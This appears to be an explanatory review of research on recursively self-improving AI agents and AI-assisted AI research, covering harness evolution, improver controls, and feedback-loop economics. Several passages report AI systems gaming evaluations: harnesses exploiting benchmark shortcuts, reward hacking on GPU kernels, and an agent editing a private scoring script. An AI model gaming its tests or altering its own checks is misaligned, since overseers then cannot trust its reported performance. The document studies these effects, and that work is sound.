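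The compute match can be wrong in either direction. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on SWE-bench, the original harness got three attempts per task instead of two, and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed. This scoring rule favors repeated attempts, so $T$ may be too high and $G$ too low.

The original harness's call budget can also be too small. Suppose an evolved LiveMath harness answers the 21 questions with the recurring option without calling the model, and makes five calls on each of the other 14. It averages two calls per question, so the original harness also gets two. Once the shortcut is disabled, the evolved harness makes five calls on every question, and any gain from the three extra calls counts towards $G$.

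Average compute also doesn't show which tasks an agent used more compute on. *DarwinX* (2026) describes an evolved harness that used about four times as many tokens as its predecessor on the six tasks that only it solved, but took hardly more turns on the 69 that both solved. The paper argues that the gain comes from the harness, which has learned when to keep working. It adds that a different harness, set to a higher reasoning effort, scored 78.0%, compared with 83.2% for the evolved one. Both findings fit that explanation, but neither shows whether the predecessor would have solved the six tasks with four times the tokens. Finding out would require running it with that many tokens, as HDA's compute-matched baseline requires.

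The published percentages can hide a bad result because HDA caps them. In this invented example, the scores are:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 40 |
| Original with matched compute | 55 |
| Evolved | 60 |
| Evolved without shortcuts | 45 |

The gain is 20 points, with 15 from shortcuts ($O=15$), 15 from extra compute ($T=15$) and a remainder of −10 ($G=-10$). HDA would attribute 75% of the gain to shortcuts, cap the share for compute at the remaining 25%, and set $G$ to zero. But without its shortcuts, the evolved harness is 10 points worse than the original with the same compute. Similarly, on CREATE with a 35-billion-weight Qwen model, the original harness scored higher than the evolved one when given the same compute, yet the reported split is 100% compute.

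A large remainder can also reflect a poor starting harness. Jin and colleagues tested an 18-word instruction to give short answers on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The instruction raised the score by 66.2 points with a minimal harness, but by only 2.2 with one that enforced an answer format and reported errors. Even without the instruction, 96.1% of the model's responses under the minimal harness contained a correct answer, but not in the required form.

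HDA doesn't count the compute used in the search, whereas Wang and colleagues counted the attempts made during it. A remainder of 100% therefore doesn't show that the search was worth the compute it used.

### Runs in which the agent edited itself

In the Meta-Harness and SkillOpt runs, Opus 4.8 edited harnesses for other models, most of them far weaker. Only the three AHE runs used the same model, Opus 4.8, as both improver and task agent:

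| Benchmark | Gain | Shortcuts | Extra compute | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 48.6 points | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CREATE | 6.9 units | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0 points | – | – | – |

After subtracting the effects of shortcuts and extra compute, the only gain left in the three runs is 1.8 units on CREATE. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) that its evolved harness generalises strongly across tasks and models. But three runs can't refute that claim, and all three used the same model, so they provide no evidence about how the harnesses perform with other models.

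The skill experiments by Liu and colleagues are more encouraging. They also used one model both to solve the tasks and to revise the skill, and they gave the original skill extra attempts as a control. These are the results for GPT-5.5:

| Benchmark | Original skill | Original skill, several attempts | Evolved skill, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (question answering) | 75.6% | 77.5% | 77.9% |
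| SpreadsheetBench | 50.5% | 54.8% | 85.8% |

The middle column counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, which favours the original skill. Even so, extra attempts explain only 4 of the 35 points gained on SpreadsheetBench. They explain most of the small gain on SearchQA. The SpreadsheetBench result is among the strongest in favour of self-editing.

This comparison controls for compute but not for shortcuts. Much of the spreadsheet gain came from correcting one fault. The agent had been writing formulas into cells that the grading software read as empty, and the evolved skill included an instruction to reopen the file and check the values. Part of that benefit may be specific to the benchmark, because ordinary spreadsheet programs usually calculate formulas when someone opens the file. The gain persisted when the researchers reworded the tasks, added distractions or changed the required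 output. It shrank to 2.9 points on spreadsheets from new sources with tasks of a different kind or difficulty.

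## Testing whether the agent became better at improving itself

GPT-5.5's evolved skill helps it with spreadsheets, but that doesn't show that GPT-5.5 got better at writing new skills. A recursive gain is a greater ability to produce improvements with the same resources. To test for one, researchers have to change the improver and keep everything else the same.

### Letting the original improver make every edit

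The simplest test is the frozen-improver control. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), each parent edits a copy of its own code. Zhang and colleagues compared this with a version in which the starting agent edits every copy. The control also keeps an archive, so its task agents can improve from one generation to the next, but the agent editing them stays the same. The control's task agents improved in the early rounds, then their gains tapered off, and the full system finished ahead on both SWE-bench and Polyglot.

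*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by Sakana AI, one of the system's developers, says that an agent's better coding score "means it has also gotten better at improving itself". The technical paper calls this an assumption. It is reasonable because editing an agent is a coding task, but the link seems loose. In the finished DGM runs examined by the Huxley-Gödel Machine's developers, an agent's score correlated only weakly with the best score among its descendants. A control that freezes the improver gives better evidence than the score because it varies which agent does the editing. The control doesn't always show a large effect, and in SelfSearch the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

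The effect was much larger for hyperagents, whose improver is part of the program they can edit. Zhang and colleagues ran both versions five times, for 100 rounds each. The table gives median scores on held-out tests, with 95% intervals.

| Task | Improver can change | Original improver makes every edit |
|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Robot reward design | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |

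These intervals come from redrawing the five results at random, with repeats allowed, and taking the median each time. With five runs, each interval extends from the worst run to the best. Every run with an editable improver therefore beat every run with a frozen one, on both tasks. If freezing the improver made no difference, the chance of this on a given task would be 1 in 252, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

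But the frozen improver was very basic, so beating it doesn't show much. The hyperagents did not differ significantly from a DGM with a fixed procedure that people had adapted to these tasks.

The two tasks also weren't independent. A version that failed completely at paper review got zero for the robot runs it had not yet attempted, so the control's trouble with paper review made its robot scores less informative during the search.

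### Scoring the improver with imp@k

Zhang and colleagues also measured the improver directly, with a score they call improvement@k, or imp@k. An improver $M$ starts from a task agent $A$ and may generate up to $k$ new task agents. The score is how much better the best of them is than $A$:

$$\text{imp@}k(M,A,\mathcal G,\mathcal T)=\max_{A'\in\mathcal A^{(k)}}\text{Evaluate}(A',\mathcal T)-\text{Evaluate}(A,\mathcal T)$$

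Here $\mathcal G$ is the outer loop, $\mathcal T$ is the set of tasks, and $\mathcal A^{(k)}$ is the set of new agents. If $A$ scores 0.20 and the best new agent scores 0.50, imp@k is 0.30. In practice, the researchers choose the best agent by its validation score and report its score on separate test tasks, which avoids rewarding a lucky test score. Because the improver can't change during the measurement, imp@k measures how well it produces task agents, but not how well it produces better improvers.

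The test task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, was new to all the agents. The agent sees a problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines, then chooses one of four grades. Its score is how often it agrees with human experts.

They took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs on papers and robots. They chose agents whose descendants had improved quickly, using this growth score:

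$$\text{growth}(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d}0.6^{\,n_d}\,(S_d-S_a)$$

The sum covers all $N$ descendants $d$ of agent $a$. $S_a$ and $S_d$ are the two agents' scores, and $n_d$ is the number of generations between them, so gains in later generations count for less. Suppose an agent scores 40%, its two children score 50% and 45%, and a grandchild scores 60%. The growth score is $(10\times0.6+5\times0.6+20\times0.36)/3=5.4$ points. This formula can favour an agent whose own score was low by chance, since its descendants then seem to have improved more. That would lead to a worse choice of agent, but it can't inflate the result on mathematics grading, which wasn't used to choose the agent.

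After 50 new agents, the results were:

| System | Improver | Median imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | Initial | 0.0 | 0.0–0.0 |
| DGM | Evolved on papers and robots | 0.0 | 0.0–0.010 |
| Hyperagents | Initial | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Hyperagents | Evolved on papers and robots | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

The evolved DGM agents came from the version that people had adapted for tasks involving papers and robots. Those agents had become good at the two tasks but were no better than the starting agent at producing graders.

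### Transplanting the improver alone

The runs with evolved hyperagents started with both an evolved improver and an evolved task agent, and either could have helped, so Zhang and colleagues ran a transplant test. A hyperagent is the starting program plus a chain of edits, so they could sort the edits by the file each one changed. They removed every edit to the task agent to transplant only the improver, and every edit to the improver to transplant only the task agent.

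| Transplanted part | imp@50 in the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Improver | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the improver. In the first and third rows, two improvers start from the same task agent and get the same number of attempts on fresh tasks, which is close to the comparison Lu recommends. This comparison is the most direct evidence so far that self-modification can make an agent better at producing improvements.

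The imp@50 score doesn't show which parts of the evolved improver helped. Zhang and colleagues could test their view that the performance tracker and the memory matter by removing each one separately and measuring imp@50 again.

### The same output fault in both places

The initial grader scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format. The model behind it, o4-mini, may have been capable of grading, so part of the 0.62 gain comes from fixing the format. Picking grades at random in the correct format would score 0.25 on average.

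None of the twenty results in the transplant test lies between 0.19 and 0.54. This gap suggests a barrier that only some runs get past. While every version scores zero, the scores give the outer loop no basis for selecting the more promising ones. Once the format is right, a reasonable prompt may be enough for a score near 0.6. ProofAutoGrader, a prompt that other researchers wrote for this benchmark, scored 0.670 on the same test.

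The evolved improvers also had relevant experience. Their first task agent in paper review had failed in the same way as the first task agent in mathematics grading. An improver that had learned to check the output format first would do very well here, even if it were not much better at anything else. Its progress would still be real, but narrower than "learning to improve" suggests.

A fairer test would start from a grader that already works. Zhang and colleagues came close to this when they combined ProofAutoGrader with an evolved improver. After 200 rounds, the best agent scored 0.700 on the test tasks, up from 0.670. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, mostly because the new grader was better at recognising partly correct solutions. Format repair can't explain that gain. But the full benchmark includes the tasks that guided the search, and the researchers did not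 run the initial improver from the same starting point. The improver's evolution may therefore have contributed nothing to the four-point gain.

### A head start that more search can also buy

In another experiment, the improvers could keep changing, and the search on mathematics grading ran for 200 rounds. The median final score was 0.640 (0.550–0.720) for runs that started from evolved hyperagents and 0.610 (0.510–0.680) for runs that started from the initial agent. The difference is not statistically significant.

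The simplest explanation is that an evolved hyperagent starts ahead, but a longer search from scratch can catch up. Scores may also have reached a ceiling, since both results are close to ProofAutoGrader's, and Zhang and colleagues report that progress levels off within a few hundred rounds. On a task with more room for improvement, the evolved hyperagents might have stayed ahead. Under either explanation, the result gives little support to the paper's suggestion that improvements accumulate from one run to the next.

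A head start can still be worth paying for. The paper's average token counts allow a rough estimate, at 0.33 million tokens per round for editing and 0.11 million for testing a grader on 100 tasks:

| Search on mathematics grading | Tokens (millions) | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| From the initial agent, 200 rounds | 88 | 0.610 |
| From an evolved hyperagent, 50 rounds | 22 | 0.630 |
| The same, including the earlier run on papers and robots | 106 | 0.630 |

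Evolving a hyperagent on other tasks first takes more rounds in total than starting from scratch if there is only one new task. With a second new task, the earlier run saves at least as many rounds as it used, provided that a search from scratch really needs all 200 rounds.

These averages may not apply to evolved improvers. Each round is one chance to produce a new agent, but an improver can make as many model calls during it as the time limit allows. Zhang and colleagues point out that it could even run a small evolutionary search within a single round. The transplant test therefore matched the number of rounds but not the compute, and showing a recursive gain requires equal resources. The difference in compute could matter a lot. When Xie and colleagues matched tokens in their own experiment with hyperagents, most of the measured advantage disappeared.

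Zhang and colleagues write that their results, which come from benchmarks with fixed tasks and evaluators, "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

### AIDE² and the ignition test

One way to avoid the problem with rounds is to give every agent the same amount of money. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, did this with AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI. It rewrites the harness of a research agent, a program that repeatedly edits code to improve a measurable result, such as the accuracy of a trained model. Each rewrite goes through these steps:

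1. An outer-loop agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, and rewrites the best one so far.
2. The new research agent receives a set of tasks, each with existing code and a public score to improve. It tries new versions until it has spent the task's dollar budget, which covers both its tokens and the cost of running its code.
3. It returns one solution per task, and the software scores these on private data.
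4. The average private score is the agent's grade, and the rewrite replaces the previous best agent if its grade is higher.

In symbols, the grade of agent $a$ over $T$ tasks is

$$g(a)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{\text{priv}}(\hat x_t)$$

where $\hat x_t$ is the solution it returns for task $t$ and $r_t^{\text{priv}}$ is the private score. The tasks involve training machine-learning models, solving contest-style optimisation problems and improving the harnesses of other agents. The agent's job is to improve code at a fixed cost, so its grade is closer to a direct measure of an improver than a score for fixing bugs.

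In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Its grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE-human, a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and put its whole history into each prompt. The final agent divided its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and periodically continued the best solution under a different strategy. It also summarised its history, which made typical prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter on four outside benchmarks. This made the agent more efficient, because shorter prompts can leave money for more attempts within a fixed budget.

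Not every change was useful. A new rule for avoiding solutions with lucky scores never altered which solution the agent chose. Another change fixed the private scoring script for one task, which crashed on every test case if a single one failed. Srikanth and colleagues present this patch as a sign of good behaviour, since the agent repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. But part of the rise in the grade may come from the repair.

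The outside benchmarks are therefore better evidence. They cover contest problems, two kinds of machine-learning work and weather forecasting, and the final agent matched or beat AIDE-human on all four. An agent from the middle of the run beat the final one on two of them, so later rewrites did not help on every benchmark.

The researchers also tested for reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving the intended goal. The agents sped up small GPU programs in isolation, and the researchers then checked how much of the speed-up carried over to real training runs. The share of cases that counted as reward hacking fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one. AIDE-human's rate was 39%, but with 38 cases, that is only about three more cases than the final agent had.

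Despite the paper's title, none of these results shows a recursive gain. AIDE-human, using Claude Opus 4.7, was the outer-loop agent for the whole main run, while the research agents used Gemini 3 Flash. In effect, the main run was a frozen-improver run with a strong, human-built improver.

Srikanth and colleagues tested an improved agent as the next improver, in what they call the ignition test. They took AIDE-47, the best agent from the first half of the run, and used it as the outer-loop agent in three new runs of 50 steps. Three other runs used AIDE-human instead. In all six runs, the improver started by rewriting AIDE-47. The average final grades were 0.780 with AIDE-47 as the improver and 0.782 with AIDE-human. AIDE-47 got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for AIDE-human, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to call either one better.

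Three runs of each improver could hardly have settled the question. Even if all three AIDE-47 runs had beaten all three AIDE-human runs, equally good improvers would produce that result by luck 1 time in 20. The main run had also made five of its seven improvements by the time it produced AIDE-47, so there may have been little left for either improver to find.

Comparing AIDE-47 with AIDE-human is the right way to decide whether to promote AIDE-47 to the outer loop. But to find out whether the rewrites had made the agent better at making improvements, the researchers would have to compare AIDE-47 with the agent it evolved from. AIDE-human started well ahead of that agent on the research tasks, so a tie with AIDE-human could hide a considerable gain.

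### Writing good updates and profiting from them

In the ignition test, one agent writes the changes and another has to benefit from them. When an agent edits itself, a single score combines the two abilities. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, separated them by pairing different models as improver and task agent. If $\Delta(f,e)$ is the gain of task model $f$ with updates from improver $e$, they define

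$$\Delta_{\text{update}}(e)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal F^*|}\sum_{f\in\mathcal F^*}\Delta(f,e),\qquad \Delta_{\text{benefit}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal E^*}\Delta(f,e)$$

One metric measures how much an improver helps a fixed group of three task models, $\mathcal F^*$. A second metric measures the largest gain a task model gets from any of three fixed improvers, $\mathcal E^*$.

The seven improvers produced similar gains, with the best and worst at most 3.1 points apart on each of three benchmarks. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest, produced the largest gain on SkillsBench, which tests whether agents can use written procedures. Its updates raised the score by 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for updates by Claude Opus 4.6. On one data-processing task, both models wrote a skill with essentially the same steps, and either version enabled Opus to solve it.

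Task models differed much more in how much they gained, shown here in percentage points. MCP-Atlas tests the use of external tools.

| Task model | SWE-bench score before updates | Gain on SWE-bench | Gain on MCP-Atlas | Gain on SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 3.6 | 15.1 |
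| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |

On SWE-bench and MCP-Atlas, models of middling strength gained most. Strong models had less room to improve, and the weakest often failed to use the help they were given. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B opened a skill in 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus. When Qwen opened one, a model acting as judge found that it followed the instructions 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus. Qwen's adherence fell during a task, from 0.52 just after it opened the skill to 0.13 at the end.

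Opus solves about twenty times as many SWE-bench tasks as Qwen3-32B, yet the two are almost equally good at writing updates. If this holds generally, a better coding score would be weak evidence that an agent is better at improving itself, contrary to what the DGM assumes.

That conclusion probably goes too far. The improvers could edit only skills, prompts and memories, and writing useful instructions is easier than rewriting an agent's control code. GPT-3.5, for example, made the improver in STOP worse on average. Lin and colleagues also averaged scores over the whole stream of tasks, including early ones that the agent attempted before the improver had written anything. This makes the improvers look more alike than they would at the end of the stream.

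Opus, Sonnet and Qwen3-235B, the three task models used to judge improvers, were also fairly capable. A small model may write good instructions for them and still be unable to improve its own performance. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) reports that the same skill can help frontier models and leave weak ones unchanged or worse, even when the skill already includes the requirements they violate. Weak models tended to drift when they revised their own skills from records of their attempts, but they kept their gains when they also had a fixed guide to how such skills fail. If a weak model fails to improve itself, researchers should therefore try its edits on a stronger task agent before concluding that the edits were bad.

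## How much of the gain comes from human engineers and stronger models

People supply at least five parts of a self-modifying system: the starting agent, the instructions for self-improvement, the tasks, the evaluator and the outer loop. An AI company supplies a sixth, the foundation model, which most of these systems never change. All six are in place before the agent's first edit, but they can determine how far the score rises. Researchers can measure how much each part matters by changing it and repeating the run.

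### Changing one human-made part at a time

Researchers can easily vary the starting agent. In mathematics grading, Zhang and colleagues reached a median score of 0.610 after 200 rounds of search from a very basic agent. The hand-written ProofAutoGrader scored 0.670 before any search, and a search starting from it reached 0.700. Most of that 0.700 therefore came from the people who wrote ProofAutoGrader.

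Smaller head starts are easier to miss. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) spent part of their runs writing tools to edit a few lines of a file, which counts as self-improvement. Human engineers had already given the first hyperagent such a tool, an editor that could view a range of lines, replace or insert text, undo an edit and shorten long output.

Researchers can measure the effect of the tasks by evolving agents on different tasks and giving them the same final test. When tested on SWE-bench, the DGM agent that evolved on SWE-bench gained 30 points, while the one that evolved on Polyglot gained 4.5. The two runs also used different foundation models, so the choice of tasks may explain only part of the gap.

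The evaluator is harder to remove because most outer loops need a score. SelfSearch comes closest to removing it. Its agents edited themselves without seeing benchmark results and did about as well as two searches that used scores from ten tasks, so scores from so few tasks probably added little.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the outer loop by removing the archive, so that each new hyperagent replaced the last. The median fell from 0.710 to 0.0 in paper review and from 0.372 to 0.116 in robot reward design. Freezing the improver had lowered the medians to 0.0 and 0.213. On these tasks, the human-designed archive mattered about as much as the agent's ability to edit its own improver. The two effects can't be added together, because removing either one eliminated the median gain in paper review.

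### Instructions that people rewrote

Zhang and colleagues adapted the DGM's coding prompt for tasks involving papers and robots. They then compared the adapted DGM with the original and with hyperagents, running each five times. The table gives median scores on held-out tests, with 95% intervals.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
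| DGM with the adapted prompt | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

The adaptation made a large difference, although the new prompt is not much more elaborate than the old one. The original is a request for a plan to improve "the agent's coding ability" and includes a bug report, the agent's patch and the benchmark's private tests. The adapted prompt is a request for a plan to improve "the coding/task agent" and includes the code of both agents, a description of the task and a report on the results. It contains no advice about judging papers or designing rewards. The engineers mainly helped by directing the DGM to the relevant program and evidence.

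Hyperagents had higher medians on both tasks, but neither difference is statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired runs. With only five pairs, the test could easily miss a real advantage. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32, or 0.031, and hyperagents would have to win all five pairs to get it. Losing even the closest pair would raise the p-value to 0.0625.

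The results are good evidence that hyperagents can replace this piece of engineering. The hyperagents started with a one-line instruction that nobody had adapted to either task, yet even their worst run equalled the adapted DGM's median in paper review and slightly beat it in robot reward design.

The evidence that hyperagents do better than engineers is weaker. In robot reward design, the adapted DGM often failed to discover jumping, which hyperagents almost always found. This is promising, but confirming an advantage would take more runs and a stronger human comparison, such as an engineer given the same number of rounds to improve the prompt.

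Even full success here would automate only one human task, because people still chose the problems, wrote the evaluators and designed the archive. Zhang and colleagues note that every working system has some fixed boundary, and that adding another agent to improve the improver would only move that boundary up a level.

### Knowledge from a stronger model

When a strong model edits a weaker agent, it can write its own knowledge into the agent's code, which Ding and colleagues call distillation. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote recipes for ALFWorld's household tasks. The two smallest Qwen models contributed nothing to the scores of the harnesses that contained them.

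Opus was less successful at editing its own harness than at editing harnesses for Qwen models. On SWE-bench, its edits raised the scores of four Qwen models by 8 to 33 points with one search method, but its own score did not change with another. Opus may have had little room to improve, or its edits may have added nothing it didn't already know. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, especially since the search methods also differed.

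A better test would have the weak and strong models separately edit the weak model's harness, starting from the same version and with the same budget. The difference between the weak model's scores with the two edited harnesses would show what the stronger editor added. In the closest existing test, by Lin and colleagues, weak and strong improvers produced similar gains, so a stronger editor doesn't always add much. But those improvers couldn't write control code, which let Opus bypass the weaker model altogether in ALFWorld.

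Researchers can also choose tasks that the editor has never seen. Ding and colleagues expect the ALFWorld recipes to fail on unfamiliar tasks after even small changes, because the recipes depend on fixed sentence patterns.

### Moving evolved code to another model

A newer foundation model can raise a score more than a whole search does, which is probably why the Mendel Gödel Machine started ahead of the Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent. To compare the two causes directly, researchers need scores for the old and new code with both the old and new models. The DGM's published results include such comparisons:

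| Benchmark | Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | A Claude model | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

On Polyglot, switching to a stronger model without any self-modification added 17.8 points, slightly more than the 16.5 points from 80 rounds of self-modification. Doing both added 19.1 points, only 1.3 more than the stronger model alone. Self-modification and the stronger model seem to have fixed many of the same failures.

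SWE-bench shows the opposite pattern. Switching to the newer model lowered the starting agent's score by one point but raised the evolved agent's by 9.5 points. This is probably because the starting agent's crude file editing limited both models, while the evolved agent's better tools let the newer model do more.

Replacing the model therefore contributed more than the edits in one case and had no effect without them in the other. A better model will probably make edits that compensate for a model's weakness less useful, but it may make edits that remove an obstacle in the harness more useful. Testing the evolved code with a newer model is an easy way to find out which kind of edit a search has produced.

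### The laboratory as a self-improving system

An AI company also improves itself when its staff use current models to help build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that public benchmarks can't show how much this speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its model Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, called "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at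 AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

In the same month, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report that accompanies the model, found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. This is consistent with the index, which measures how much of the work AI does and how independently, not how much AI speeds up progress. Measuring that speedup, as the system card tries to do, requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI.

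A simple calculation shows why a high share of the work need not mean a large speedup. Suppose the index's percentages correspond to how long the work would take people, and the tasks have to follow one another. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time at all and nothing else changed, the remaining 74% would take as long as before. Progress would be $1/0.74$, or 1.35 times, as fast. But AI also helps with most of the other work. If it made 90% of the work 2.25 times as fast, overall progress would double:

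$$\frac{1}{0.10+0.90/2.25}=2$$

The published percentages fit both cases, so the index can't show whether progress has doubled. A single slow step can also limit the benefit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code.

The index is also a self-assessment. Anthropic based it on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. For example, a model might credit Claude with an idea that a researcher suggested in an unrecorded conversation. Outside reviewers could check for such errors by rating a sample of the same records.

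There is also no recent period without AI assistance to use as a baseline. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that for years people have used each generation of models to write code for the next.

### Measuring the feedback loop while staff and compute grow

AI could speed up its own development through a loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help people find better algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong this loop must be for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. Their condition is

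$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which increases as developers need less compute to train a model to a given level. $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort, which combines staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. The elasticity $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ measures how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and the elasticity $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency.

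The first term accounts for growth in staff and compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and they estimate that staff and compute for experiments also roughly triple. The ratio of growth in efficiency to growth in these inputs is therefore about 1, so the historical growth in efficiency is not by itself evidence that AI is speeding up research.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ at about 6.5. The loop can then sustain an acceleration only if each additional point on the index raises research effort by about $1/6.5$, or 15%.

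To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period, studies had found no clear productivity benefit from AI in engineering. Anthropic engineers later reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the whole increase came from those 16 points, the effect per point is

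$$\frac{\ln 4}{16}\approx0.087$$

or about 9%. The strength of the loop is then $1\times0.087\times6.5\approx0.56$, well below the threshold of 1. Engineers would have to become about 12 times as productive over the same 16 points to reach it.

Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Making people more productive by some factor also raises total research effort by a smaller factor, because research needs compute as well as people. But they expect the benefit per point to be rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

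The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold growth per year for the whole process of building a model. The table shows the results of their formula for both growth rates, with either a fourfold or a twofold productivity gain. Twofold is the top of the range that technical workers reported in a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

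| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Twofold productivity gain | Fourfold productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10× | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The loop passes the threshold only when both estimates are high. That case also assumes that research effort still triples each year, but it may now be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the first term and weaken the estimated loop.

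### Fast progress without a stronger loop

A laboratory can speed up simply by hiring more people and buying more chips. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates this kind of growth from feedback with a number similar to the reproduction number of a disease:

$$\mathcal R_{AI}=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

The gain $a$ is how much a small improvement in AI could raise later research productivity, $\chi$ is the fraction of that gain that survives review, testing and deployment, and $\sigma$ is how much harder further progress becomes. The effects of improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if $\mathcal R_{AI}$ is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

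Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 10%, but only 60% of that benefit gets through the development process, and the remaining problems become 8% harder. Then $\mathcal R_{AI}=0.6\times10/8=0.75$. In Burtsev's basic model, doubling the compute could double the pace of progress but would leave $\mathcal R_{AI}$ unchanged. Faster code review that let 90% of the benefit through would raise it to 1.13. Rapid progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification.

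The loop can also extend beyond one company, and a measurement inside a single company would not detect this. Suppose two companies each have a value of 0.7 on their own, and each gains 0.4 from the other's improvements. In Burtsev's model, their combined value is 1.1, so improvements amplify across the pair even though neither company could sustain them alone.

Better estimates would require data that companies mostly keep private. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how much companies spend on staff, experiments and AI researchers, and on what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on what laboratories spend running AI for research. They also suggest experiments that randomly vary how much research labour and compute teams get, possibly using AI labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make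 with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A company could measure the contribution of a better model by randomly giving some teams access to it before others and comparing their research output.
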